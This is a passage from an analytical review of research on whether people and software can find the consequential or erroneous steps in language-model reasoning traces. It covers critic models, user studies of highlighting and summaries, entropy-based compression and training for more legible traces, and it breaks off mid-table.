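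Suppose a trace has 100 steps and two are consequential. If a reader ranks those two first and tenth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/10 at the tenth, and the score is roughly their average, 0.6. If the reader ranks them 25th and 50th, precision is 0.04 at both points, so the score is also 0.04. Over many traces, a random ranking scores about 0.02, the same as the share of consequential steps.

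Even an ideal reader would not score 1, because the measurements come from 50 continuations per step and contain some chance error. Du and colleagues estimated the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, by splitting the continuations in half, ranking the steps using one half, and scoring that ranking against labels from the other. The ceiling was about 0.6, which is a cautious estimate because each half contains only 25 continuations per step.

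#### How well the models did

| Reader | Solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | All | About 0.02 |
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 |
| Trained critics | Wrong answers | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Trained critics | Right answers | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | All | About 0.6 |

The best judge did better than chance but scored about one-ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge did no better than a random ranking. When judges instead estimated the probability of the final answer before and after each step, their scores were near chance at every model size.

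Training helped the critics much more when the answer was wrong. They reached about half of the ceiling on those solutions, compared with 10% to 20% of it on solutions with right answers. Of the stronger critics' most confident choices, the top 0.5% of steps, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right.

Du and colleagues suggest two explanations for the higher score. Mistakes may be easier to recognise than the ideas that lead to a correct solution. Alternatively, critics may have just picked the step that stated the final answer, which was often the consequential step in solutions with wrong answers. If so, the higher score would matter little to users, who can already see which step states the answer.

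The critic with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 27 billion. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the text contains little usable information about which steps mattered. That is plausible, because a step's advantage depends partly on what the model would have written otherwise, which the text does not show. However, the training solutions came from a pool of only 150 problems, and a shortage of examples could also have held back the larger critics.

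These results come from solutions that a small model wrote with thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, the critics scored 0.04 to 0.07, and the ceiling was also lower, at about 0.3. The critics also generally did worse at finding steps that changed the chance of the correct answer than steps that changed the chance of the model's own answer. Users might care more about steps that affect the correct answer's chance, since these include the ones that led the model away from a solution.

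A human expert might notice things that these models missed, but Du and colleagues did not test people. The judges could also compare the model's answer with the reference answer, which users do not have when they judge a trace.

### Finding errors in short explanations

A user who can find the mistake in an explanation does not need to know what else influenced the model. Lim and colleagues asked the 50 students in their experiment on six formats to name the most important step and to find planted errors.

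GPT-5 wrote the texts from six different prompts. The texts were explanations from its visible answers, not its hidden traces, and averaged only 3.79 steps. The problems covered school mathematics, factual questions and logic. Each student worked on one problem for each part of the study and saw it in all six formats, in random order.

The table includes agreement on the key step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all texts with a planted error in which students found the right step.

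| Format | Preferred overall | Agreement on key step | Right step, among students who chose one | Right step, all texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 0.34 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 0.30 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% |
| Several solutions and a vote | 0% | 0.37 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 0.26 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% |
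| Subproblems | 22% | 0.19 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 0.11 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% |

#### Agreement on the key step

Agreement was low in every format, even though students had only about four steps to choose from. Part of the reason may be that the question asked which step "most directly leads to (or is most important to generate)" the answer. A student could reasonably choose either the last calculation, which directly gives the answer, or the earlier idea that made that calculation possible.

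Lim and colleagues measured agreement because they considered the correct links between steps too hard to define. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for correctness, since Levy and colleagues' participants often agreed on a wrong option.

The students also had to say where the reasoning changed to a different interpretation or approach. Between 45% and 64% named a step, depending on the format. Lim and colleagues treat the rest as having missed a change, but "none" could be the right answer, since a correct four-step solution may never change its approach.

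#### Locating the error

Students found the planted error much more often in plain step-by-step text than in the format they preferred most, which set out a plan before the solution. Those who chose a step were right 95.5% of the time with plain text and 57.1% of the time with a plan. Including students who reported no error or could not say where it was lowers these rates to 88% and 50%, but the difference remains large. The rate for the subproblems format drops more, from 90.5% to 73%.

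A plan may make errors harder to locate because the same calculation or assumption can appear in both the plan and the solution. A student who notices a problem might then choose the wrong one of the two related steps. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The difference between formats is less certain than it looks from the percentages. For plain text and plans, the researchers planted errors in only three mathematics problems and three logic problems, so the results for each format depend on six flawed texts. An error that was easy to spot in one format may have been harder to spot in another. Students also saw the same problem six times, with errors in only some of the versions, so they could compare a flawed explanation with a correct one.

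Students who located an error did not always understand it. Across all formats, they identified the type of error in only 43 (39%) of the 109 cases where they found the right step. Every planted error was a wrong calculation or a false premise, so the high score for plain text doesn't show how well students would spot omissions, which readers in the earlier experiment with planted flaws usually missed.

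The main limitation of the finding is that the texts were short. With four steps, a student can check every one, and random guessing would find the error about a quarter of the time. A reader of a 300-step trace has to choose which steps to check.

### Longer traces

Even specialists often disagree about where a longer trace goes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used traces with real model mistakes rather than planted ones, and physicists labelled most of the traces. In a pilot, six annotators assessed the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The main study therefore used only annotators' judgements of whether the final answer was correct and whether the trace contained an error.

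A reasoning error also doesn't necessarily change the answer. Of the full set of 237 traces, 24 contained an error but still ended in a correct answer.

Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks through a long series of actions, come closer to the question of which step decided the outcome. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the mistake responsible for an agent's failure, ignoring mistakes the agent later corrected. The researchers call this task "inherently ambiguous" and kept only the 86 records on which at least two annotators agreed. The labels therefore reflect majority opinion rather than a measurement of what caused each failure.

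Annotators did better when they had a procedure and a known failure to start from. In *CodeTracer* (2026), they started from a failed software test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the problem. Two people annotated a sample independently, and their agreement on the critical step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This suggests that people can often agree on the critical step in a long record, but chatbot users seldom have a failed test to show them that the answer is wrong.

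Without such a starting point, people look in different places. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how users diagnose errors in reasoning traces, some participants said they first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, others looked for key assumptions or results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Many found the traces too long and repetitive. Several could not connect premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself or followed several lines of reasoning. These reports come from a small group, but they offer one reason readers might disagree about which step matters.

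No published study appears to have tested whether people can find the steps in a long trace that changed the model's answer, by comparing their choices with each step's measured effect. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), annotators at master's and doctoral level rated each section of long traces for usefulness and correctness, but a section can be useful to a reader without having changed the model's answer.

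Researchers could test this directly by asking people to mark a fixed number of steps in traces already analysed by resampling. They would need many traces, because few steps in each one are consequential. They should also ask participants whether the answer is correct, since someone could find an influential step without noticing that it is false.

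## Highlighting and mapping the steps of a trace

Readers probably cannot pick out the few steps that change a model's answer, but software can estimate which ones they are. A saliency map that coloured those steps would let readers look at a few sentences instead of several pages. If people accept wrong answers mainly because checking takes too much effort, the map should help them.

That argument assumes that the steps that changed the answer are the ones a user needs to check, but often they aren't. The user studies described below marked other things, such as phases of the reasoning, facts from the question, or claims that match a source, so they show how people respond to marked text but don't test a map of influential steps.

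### Building a saliency map

A developer first has to split the trace into steps. *ReTrace*, the system that turns traces into interactive diagrams, splits them at line breaks. This is simple, but one line may contain a single equation and the next a whole paragraph. Splitting by sentence gives more even steps, although a sentence such as "So that's 13" means little without the one before it.

Each step then needs a score. Resampling every step takes too much compute for a chat product, so a developer would probably train a second model to predict the scores from the text. Judging by the critics that Du and colleagues trained, most of the highlights on a correct solution would then be on filler.

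The developer must also decide how high a step's score must be for the step to be marked. A fixed threshold leaves some traces with no marks, and users may not know whether that is good or bad. Marking the five highest-scoring steps in every trace avoids this problem, but it also marks steps that had almost no effect. Shading steps by score avoids a cut-off, but users then have to decide which shades matter.

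Finally, users need a way to get from the marks to the full text. *ReTrace* opens with a short summary of each phase, and clicking on a phase reveals its parts and then the original wording. Four experts who tried early versions all read the summaries first and opened only what seemed relevant. One said the labels helped "narrow my search space". A saliency map would serve the same purpose, but if people skip whatever it leaves unmarked, an error there becomes harder to find than in plain text.

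### Grouping steps by phase

*ReTrace* uses a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort an R1 trace into four phases instead of scoring its steps. The phases are defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. One layout shows the phases as blocks that start out equal in size. The other is a timeline that gives more space to phases with more steps.

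The layout can suggest which steps matter even without scores. In one trace from the user study, 88% of the steps were checks and refinements, so they filled most of the timeline. One participant noticed that the model had solved the problem before it began checking.

Each of the study's 18 participants used plain text and both layouts, with a different trace each time. The first four rows of the table give medians.

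| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking (points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

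The layouts made traces easier to work with, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of them to plain text. Participants also got much better at estimating how much of a trace was checking, but this means little because they could read that share off the layouts.

Nearly everyone judged the answers correctly in all three conditions. The problems were easy, such as adding 48 clips sold in April to half as many sold in May. The study therefore cannot show whether the layouts help people catch mistakes. Participants also rated the logical soundness of the reasoning at a median of 5 out of 5 with the blocks and 4 with plain text. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the blocks made the same reasoning look sounder.

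The added labels can also mislead. In an example the researchers published, a model works out how much more money Betty needs for a wallet. The label "Correction" appears beside a passage where the model repeats its sums and gets the same results. The system defines a correction as fixing something, so this passage should have been labeled a re-examination. The summary of the phase describes the answer as "rigorously verified". The answer was right, but a user who saw the same words above a wrong answer would have less reason to open the text and check it.

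### Highlighting facts from the question

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that link an answer to the question. They prompted a model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then write its solution with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see where each number in the solution came from.

For the user test, the researchers collected 60 right and 60 wrong responses to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. They made the plain version by removing the tags, so both groups saw the same wording. The 63 participants, all students, each judged ten responses, with at most two minutes per response. The acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy.

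| | Plain text | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Average time per response | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Highlighting made people faster and more willing to accept answers, especially wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 51 points to 39. If the published spreads are standard deviations across participants and the groups were about equal in size, the increase is about 2.6 standard errors for wrong answers and 0.9 for right ones. Chance could explain the increase for right answers, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit.

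Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall, because models are usually right. At these acceptance rates, highlighting raises the share of correct judgements if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If the AI answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, users with highlights would accept about 54 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones than users with plain text. They would judge about 830 answers correctly, compared with 785 for users with plain text, but someone who accepted every answer would judge 950 correctly. Highlights help only by reducing unnecessary doubt, and telling users that the AI is usually right might do the same.

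The prompt also improved the models' own accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on most types of task, but that might not offset the effect on users. If accuracy rose from 85% with plain text to 87.5% with highlights, users would still accept more wrong answers with highlights, about 56 per 1,000 answers compared with 42.

One likely reason for the harm is that the highlights show where the facts came from but not how the model used them. In the triangle problem, the 5 and the 12 would have matching colours in the question and the solution. If the solution contained 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, both highlighted numbers would be correct, and the mistake would be in the uncoloured part. A time limit probably makes this worse, because checking the colours is quicker than redoing the sum.

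The responses were ordinary worked solutions from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. A long trace from a reasoning model may repeat the same few numbers dozens of times, so colouring all of them might do less to speed people up or reassure them.

### Colours combined with other aids

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from displays that also use colour. The 125 participants, mostly undergraduates, each saw ten explanations of school mathematics problems in one of four formats. They said whether each explanation was correct and, if it was not, named the faulty step.

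The plain format was ordinary step-by-step text. The other three showed the problem and a short list of its key numbers beside the explanation, gave each quantity its own colour throughout, and had buttons for moving through the explanation step by step. One presented the explanation as text, one as lines of simple code, and one as a diagram.

| Format | Explanations judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time |
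|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, but not significantly better than one another. The differences in time between pairs of formats could be due to chance. The paper gives an identical test statistic for three different outcomes, which suggests a copying error and makes the statistical results less reliable.

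A more serious problem is that nine of every ten explanations contained a planted error. A participant who called all ten wrong would score 90%, better than the average in any group, so a display that only made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. The results for finding the faulty step are stronger evidence, because suspicion alone does not help people identify which of four to seven steps is wrong. But each person saw only one correct explanation, so the study provides very little evidence about how often the displays made people reject sound reasoning.

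It also cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of the list of key numbers, which might have helped people notice a wrong value, or the buttons, which might have encouraged them to read each step. Most participants rated the colours neutrally or positively, but Nguyen and colleagues' results show that people can find a highlighted text quicker to judge and still judge it less well.

Coloured text hurt error detection in one study and helped it in the other, perhaps because the tasks differed. Zhou and colleagues asked participants who rejected an explanation to find the faulty step, and set no time limit. Nguyen and colleagues asked only for a verdict within two minutes. Colour may help people who are searching for a mistake but reassure those who want a quick decision. An experiment could test this by using the same highlighted texts with both sets of instructions.

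### Linking claims to sources

Some displays connect an AI's statements to outside documents. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about scientific papers. It splits the AI's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims from the papers. Users can see which claims have support, and red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out.

PaperTrail's red cards could help readers notice omissions, which they often miss. PaperTrail can list omissions because it can compare the answer with the papers. A mathematics trace usually has no such reference, so a display would need another way to identify what was missing.

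In the user study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one and, for the other, a simpler interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Both interfaces had links, so the comparison shows the effect of making them more detailed.

Average trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.68 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed the draft, with 1 meaning no changes. Reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable.

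Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and the AI took around 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". If people don't have time to act on a warning, the display may make them uneasy without improving their work.

The measure of reliance may also have hidden some improvement. Someone who checks a sentence, finds it accurate and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never checks it. And a person can correct the most serious mistake in a draft by changing a single number. To find out whether PaperTrail improved the drafts, the researchers would need to count the errors before and after editing.

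### Influence and the need for checking

A saliency map that shows exactly which steps changed the model's answer may still direct users away from the mistake. In one of Zhou and colleagues' problems, a bathroom floor is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long, and the task is to find its area in square feet. The floor measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50.

In this invented case, a model answers 50 half the time and 100 the other half, depending on its method. If it converts the sides to feet, it nearly always gets 50. If it counts the tiles, it nearly always wrongly assumes that a tile half a foot wide covers half a square foot, when it covers a quarter. The table shows a trace that ends in 100 and what three kinds of display would mark. The influence display marks changes of more than 0.1.

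| Step | Chance of answering 100 after the step | Influence | Likely error | Link to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the tiles and multiply by the area of one. | 0.94 (from 0.50) | Marked | | |
| 2. There are 10 × 20 = 200 tiles. | 0.94 | | | "10" and "20" marked |
| 3. A 6-inch tile is half a foot, so it covers half a square foot. | 0.98 | | Marked, if the software catches it | "6-inch" marked |
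| 4. 200 × 0.5 = 100 square feet. | 1.00 | | | |

The only influential step is the choice of method, which is sound, so a user who checks it will find nothing wrong. The false statement in step 3 raises the chance of answering 100 by only 0.04, because a model that has chosen to count tiles will almost always make this mistake. The more consistently a model makes an error, the less influential that error appears. If the model made the same mistake whichever method it used, the map might not mark any steps.

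The leave-one-out advantage, which compares a step only with its alternatives, would flag step 3. If one in 20 continuations has something else there, step 3 scores 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.80. But step 2, which is correct and which the model needs to reach 100, could also score high. The score would identify the steps the answer depends on, so the user would still have to work out which of them is false.

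Influence does give one useful clue here, which is that the model could have taken another route at Step 1. A user who tries that route will get 50 and realise that something is wrong, but colouring the sentence doesn't show that the route exists. A product could give this warning with less computation by asking the model the question many times and reporting that half of the answers were 50. That requires one set of continuations for the whole problem instead of one set per step.

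A map of influence is more useful when a developer wants to know what led a model towards a harmful decision, or when a user wants to change the model's approach and continue from that point. Both mainly need to know what would have happened if the model had written something else.

#### Marking likely errors

Highlighting likely errors fits the user's task more closely, but it requires software that can find errors. If the software is reliable, there is little reason to show the mistake, because the product could correct it or withhold the answer. Highlighting is most useful when the software can narrow the user's search for errors but is too unreliable to decide alone.

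Suppose a 300-step trace has one false step, and the software flags 80% of false steps and 5% of sound ones. It will flag about 15 sound steps and usually the false one too, leaving users about 16 steps to check instead of 300. But a trace with no errors will also have about 15 flags, so the number of flags barely helps users tell a right answer from a wrong one. They have to judge each flagged step, and those who can't may reject more answers.

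*When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for locating errors in traces. In its user study, participants learned to use the tool, then examined a mathematics trace and an R1 trace for a question that required several pieces of information. They had to judge the solution, locate the errors and explain why they occurred. These tasks are much closer to what a careful user does than rating a display, but participants used the tool for both traces, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse with plain text.

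#### Marking links

Linking a trace to the question or a document helps users catch errors they can find by comparing the two. If the trace had copied the tile size as 8 inches, a missing or mismatched colour would make the mistake obvious. Links don't help with step 3, where the tile size is right but the conclusion is wrong. They work better for questions that depend mostly on facts in a source than for problems that require many calculations.

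A display could combine several kinds of mark, provided that users can tell them apart. If a single colour marks all "important" steps, users have to guess whether a highlighted step is influential, doubtful or well supported. Someone who mistakes a warning for a sign of support will trust a doubtful step instead of checking it.

### Checks that earlier saliency maps failed

Researchers used saliency maps on image classifiers long before they studied reasoning traces. The maps coloured the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the classifier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change completely. Some methods produced nearly the same map as before, because they mostly traced the edges of objects. These maps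 had looked convincing because people expect a bird's outline to matter for recognising a bird.

The same thing could happen with traces. A map that highlights equations and sentences beginning with "therefore" would look reasonable whether or not those steps had affected the answer. Any method that scores steps from the text alone would fail a version of Adebayo and colleagues' test, because it would give the same map for the same text even if a different model had written it or the original model's parameters had been replaced. Such a map can still be a useful prediction, but a product should not present it as a measurement of what happened inside the model.

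Resampling avoids this weakness because it uses the model's own continuations, so the scores depend on the model they describe. They could change if another model continued from the same points. The scores are still not a guide to errors, as the bathroom problem shows.

Attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each earlier word, led to a similar dispute. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that the weights in several text-processing models often didn't match other measures of importance. They also found that very different weights could leave a model's prediction almost unchanged, and concluded that attention does not meaningfully explain predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that the alternative weights had been adjusted separately for each prediction, and that a trained model might not produce them. They argued that attention can offer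 a possible explanation even if it isn't the only one.

That reply supports using attention as a research tool more than showing it to users. Users who see one highlighted version of a trace will probably assume it is the explanation, and they cannot compare it with others that fit equally well.

### Real and random highlights

To test whether the position of highlights matters, an experiment needs a group that sees the same number of highlights in random places. Otherwise, any effect might come from the colour itself, which can make a text look better organised or suggest that someone has already checked it. None of the user tests of AI reasoning described here made this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues compared highlights with no highlights, Zhou and colleagues changed several features at once, and *ReTrace* grouped the steps without ranking them.

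Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar on the models by scrambling the tags in the examples that taught them how to mark facts. Accuracy was about 2.1 percentage points lower than with correct tags, but 1.2 points higher than with no tags. The researchers suggest that the models may not have copied the random pattern. Even so, the result shows why comparing correct tags with no tags is not enough to establish that correct placement caused an improvement.

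The closest evidence from people comes from *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), in which 1,337 online workers judged documents with highlights of varying quality. On one of the three sets of documents, median accuracy was 78% with the best highlights and 67% with none. On the other two, the best highlights didn't change median accuracy, but they generally saved time.

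The researchers suggest that some workers learned that poor highlights were useless or deceptive, and read the rest of the text instead. Those workers had a chance to notice because they judged several similar documents in a row. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question doesn't have that chance, especially if they never find out whether the answer was right.

An experiment could show separate groups traces in plain text, with random highlights, with highlights on influential steps, or with highlights on likely errors. If random highlights raised acceptance of wrong answers as much as the other highlights did, the cause would be highlighting itself, whichever steps it marked. If only highlights on influential steps raised acceptance, the more likely explanation would be that people had checked a sound step and stopped there.

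## Summarising a trace and extracting its key steps

Highlighting leaves the whole trace on the screen. A product can instead show less text, by having a second model rewrite the trace or by keeping only some of the original sentences. Developers can also train a model to write a clearer trace in the first place.

An invented example helps to compare these methods. A cyclist rides 30 km at 15 km/h and returns at 10 km/h, and the question asks for the average speed over the whole trip. The correct answer is 60 km ÷ 5 hours = 12 km/h. A model writes this trace:

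1. Same distance each way, 15 km/h out and 10 km/h back.
2. The average of 15 and 10 is 12.5.
3. Wait, 30 km at 15 takes 2 hours and 30 km at 10 takes 3 hours.
4. So maybe it should be 60 km divided by the total time?
5. But the distances are equal, so I think the plain average is fine.
6. 12.5 km/h.

The answer is wrong because the cyclist spends more time at the slower speed. But sentences 3 and 4 contain everything a reader needs to find the right answer.

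### Rewriting by a second model

The simplest method is to instruct another model to shorten the trace. The instruction matters, and it differs across four published prompts. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked for the "key events and outcomes" in fewer than 100 words. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026), the model reduces each attempt in the trace to its most important conclusion, including any equation or value. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), the summary must contain enough information to reconstruct each step by filling in the details. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, told the model to remove "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops" but keep the tone and the progression of thought.

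Under the first instruction, the cyclist trace might become: "Because the two distances are equal, the average speed is the mean of the two speeds: (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12.5 km/h." This summary is short and easy to follow, but it omits the travel times and replaces the model's tentative "I think the plain average is fine" with a reason stated without doubt.

The other instructions also have risks. If sentences 3 to 5 count as a second attempt, that attempt concludes that the plain average is fine, so a summary of conclusions could make a failed check look like a confirmation. A model told to remove unnecessary loops might delete the same sentences because they didn't change the answer. A summary detailed enough to reconstruct each step would probably keep the travel times, but it would be longer.

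### Selecting and pruning sentences

An extract keeps some of the original sentences and drops the rest. It adds no new content and preserves the hedges within each sentence it keeps, but the selection can still mislead. For example, sentences 1, 2 and 6 of the cyclist trace make a tidy argument for 12.5, while 3, 4 and 6 would make most readers suspicious.

Much of the research on choosing sentences aims to save computing costs, and one popular score is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it wrote the text. For each token, the entropy is

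H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of each possible next token w. If the model is certain, the entropy is 0. If it is split evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 1 bit. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, add up the entropies of the tokens in a step to get its step entropy. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a full trace, which software splits into steps at the blank lines.
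2. The software ranks the steps by entropy.
3. It replaces the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy with a marker that says a step is missing.
4. The model receives the question and the shortened trace, and has to answer immediately.

The rationale is that a predictable step adds little information. Li and colleagues prove that the information a step adds about the answer, beyond what all the other steps provide, cannot exceed the step's entropy. But the bound applies to averages over many traces, whereas the method scores the steps of a single trace. The other steps also include later ones, so a line that derives a result adds nothing by this measure if a later line repeats the result.

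The table shows accuracy with the full trace and then with the shortened one. MATH-500 is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and AIME is a harder American competition with 30 problems a year. The first two are small models trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-based, 7B | 88.2% → 88.2% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 35.7% → 35.7% | 30–37% |
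| R1-based, 14B | 84.4% → 82.2% | 65.5% → 58.6% | 58.6% → 51.7% | 31–44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% → 91.1% | 79.3% → 81.5% | 76.9% → 76.0% | 27–45% |

Each drop of about seven points on AIME amounts to two problems, so it could be due to chance. The rise for Qwen3-8B may not be real either. Its percentages fit 23 correct answers out of 29 and then 22 out of 27, which would mean the model solved fewer problems from a smaller set.

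Li and colleagues also report that removing steps at random did much more damage. However, they removed equal numbers of steps in the two cases instead of equal amounts of text. Short steps tend to have low total entropy, and the 80% of steps that the method removed contained less than half of the tokens. A random 80% of steps would contain about 80% of the tokens, so random removal probably cut about twice as much text.

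*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a fairer comparison on six models. The researchers ranked sentences by average entropy per token and selected them up to a fixed number of tokens. They then put the selected sentences back in their original order and made the model answer from them. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, when they removed half of the trace or more, random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of the full trace's accuracy, compared with 40% to 79% for low-entropy sentences and 60% to 89% for high-entropy ones. Across the models and types of problem, neither kind of entropy selection was significantly better than random selection.

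A model's ability to answer from a selected half of its trace is poor evidence that the selection found the key steps if the model can also answer from a random half. The important information seems to be spread widely through the trace.

An extract that works for a model can also be useless to a person. When the researchers kept only the numbers from mathematics traces, the models nearly matched their full accuracy on AIME 2025 with 10% to 20% of the tokens. But this worked only when the researchers also restored the internal values the network had computed for those tokens while processing the full trace. Those values could carry information from the missing text, which a person reading only the numbers would not have.

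Entropy has the same weakness as influence when the aim is to help people find mistakes. In the bathroom problem, 19 of 20 continuations contained the same false statement about the area of a tile. A choice with those odds has an entropy of 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for the even choice between two sound methods. Removing the most predictable steps would therefore tend to delete the mistake and keep the choice of method.

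### Training a model to write a clearer trace

Developers can avoid the need for a separate summary by training the model to write a trace that is easier to follow. The main risk is that this training also changes how the model reasons.

#### Fixed sections

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to divide their output into labelled sections. In order, these contain a restatement of the problem, the facts, a plan, the worked solution, the answer, and a self-assessment with a confidence score from 0 to 10.

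First, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write these sections for 10,000 mathematics problems, and trained the models on the roughly 8,000 examples with correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, with equal rewards for four things:

- a correct final answer
- all the sections, in the right order
- mentions of the restated problem, the facts and the plan in the main reasoning
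- well-judged confidence, scored as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence divided by 10 and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

With a confidence of 8, the model earns 0.96 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 3, it earns 0.51 if it is right and 0.91 if it is wrong. The model therefore earns the most on average when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The reward for mentions is cruder, because it depends only on whether certain words appear.

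For comparison, the researchers trained other models for the same amount on ordinary traces, rewarding only correct answers. They report that their method improved interpretability by 44%, but this figure comes from automatic measures. When paid workers compared traces from the two 8-billion-parameter models on 80 problems, they found the sectioned trace easier to read in 52.4% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 46.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers clearly preferred the sectioned trace in 26.4% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 10.1%, but slight preferences more often favoured the ordinary one.

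The 8-billion-parameter model also solved fewer AIME 2025 problems with sections (57%) than without them (68%). A plan may not help users find mistakes. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, students located planted errors less often in texts that began with a plan than in plain ones.

The confidence score may be more useful because it could warn users about a wrong answer. On AIME 2024, the largest model's confidence averaged 9.4 when it was right and 6.4 when it was wrong. On the much easier GSM8K problems, the averages were 9.9 and 8.6, so a user would have to know that 8.6 is a low score for those problems. The score also seems to depend only weakly on the reasoning. Sun and colleagues replaced random words and numbers in the traces, kept the answers, and asked the model to assess itself again. Its average confidence in right answers on GSM8K fell only from 9.86 to 9.76.

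#### Traces that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a good trace should lead other readers to the same conclusion. In its method, REMUL, a "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. Software cuts the trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three "listener" models continue from each cut without seeing the rest. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the same answer, up to nine points per trace.

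A wrong answer can receive all nine points if the trace leads every listener to the same mistake. When the researchers used this reward alone, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on average across four sets of reasoning problems. They therefore added separate training on correct answers, which adjusts the model using only the words of the answer, not the trace.

With both kinds of training, average accuracy was 1.8 points higher than in the original model. In hint tests, the model acknowledged the hint 2.5 points more often. A model rated the traces' legibility at an average of 94.1 out of 100, up from 93.2. These improvements are small, and no people rated the traces.

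The traces also became slightly shorter on three of the four sets. Phrases such as "Wait" became about 10% less common, which Sivakumaran and colleagues regard as a sign of more direct reasoning. That may be true, but such phrases can also alert a reader to a problem. Misleading hints made them less common too in the experiment by Macar and colleagues, so a trace with fewer doubts isn't necessarily more reliable.

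### How readers rate summaries

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether people find summaries easier to follow. They recruited 100 people in the United States, 25 for each of four kinds of reasoning text, although the paper's introduction gives the total as 125. Each participant read five questions about the timing of events in someone's life, along with the relevant facts, the model's answer, and one kind of reasoning text.

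The four kinds were raw R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations, and verified traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. The model that wrote the explanations had also seen the trace, so they weren't quite post-hoc in the usual sense. The table gives the published medians on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
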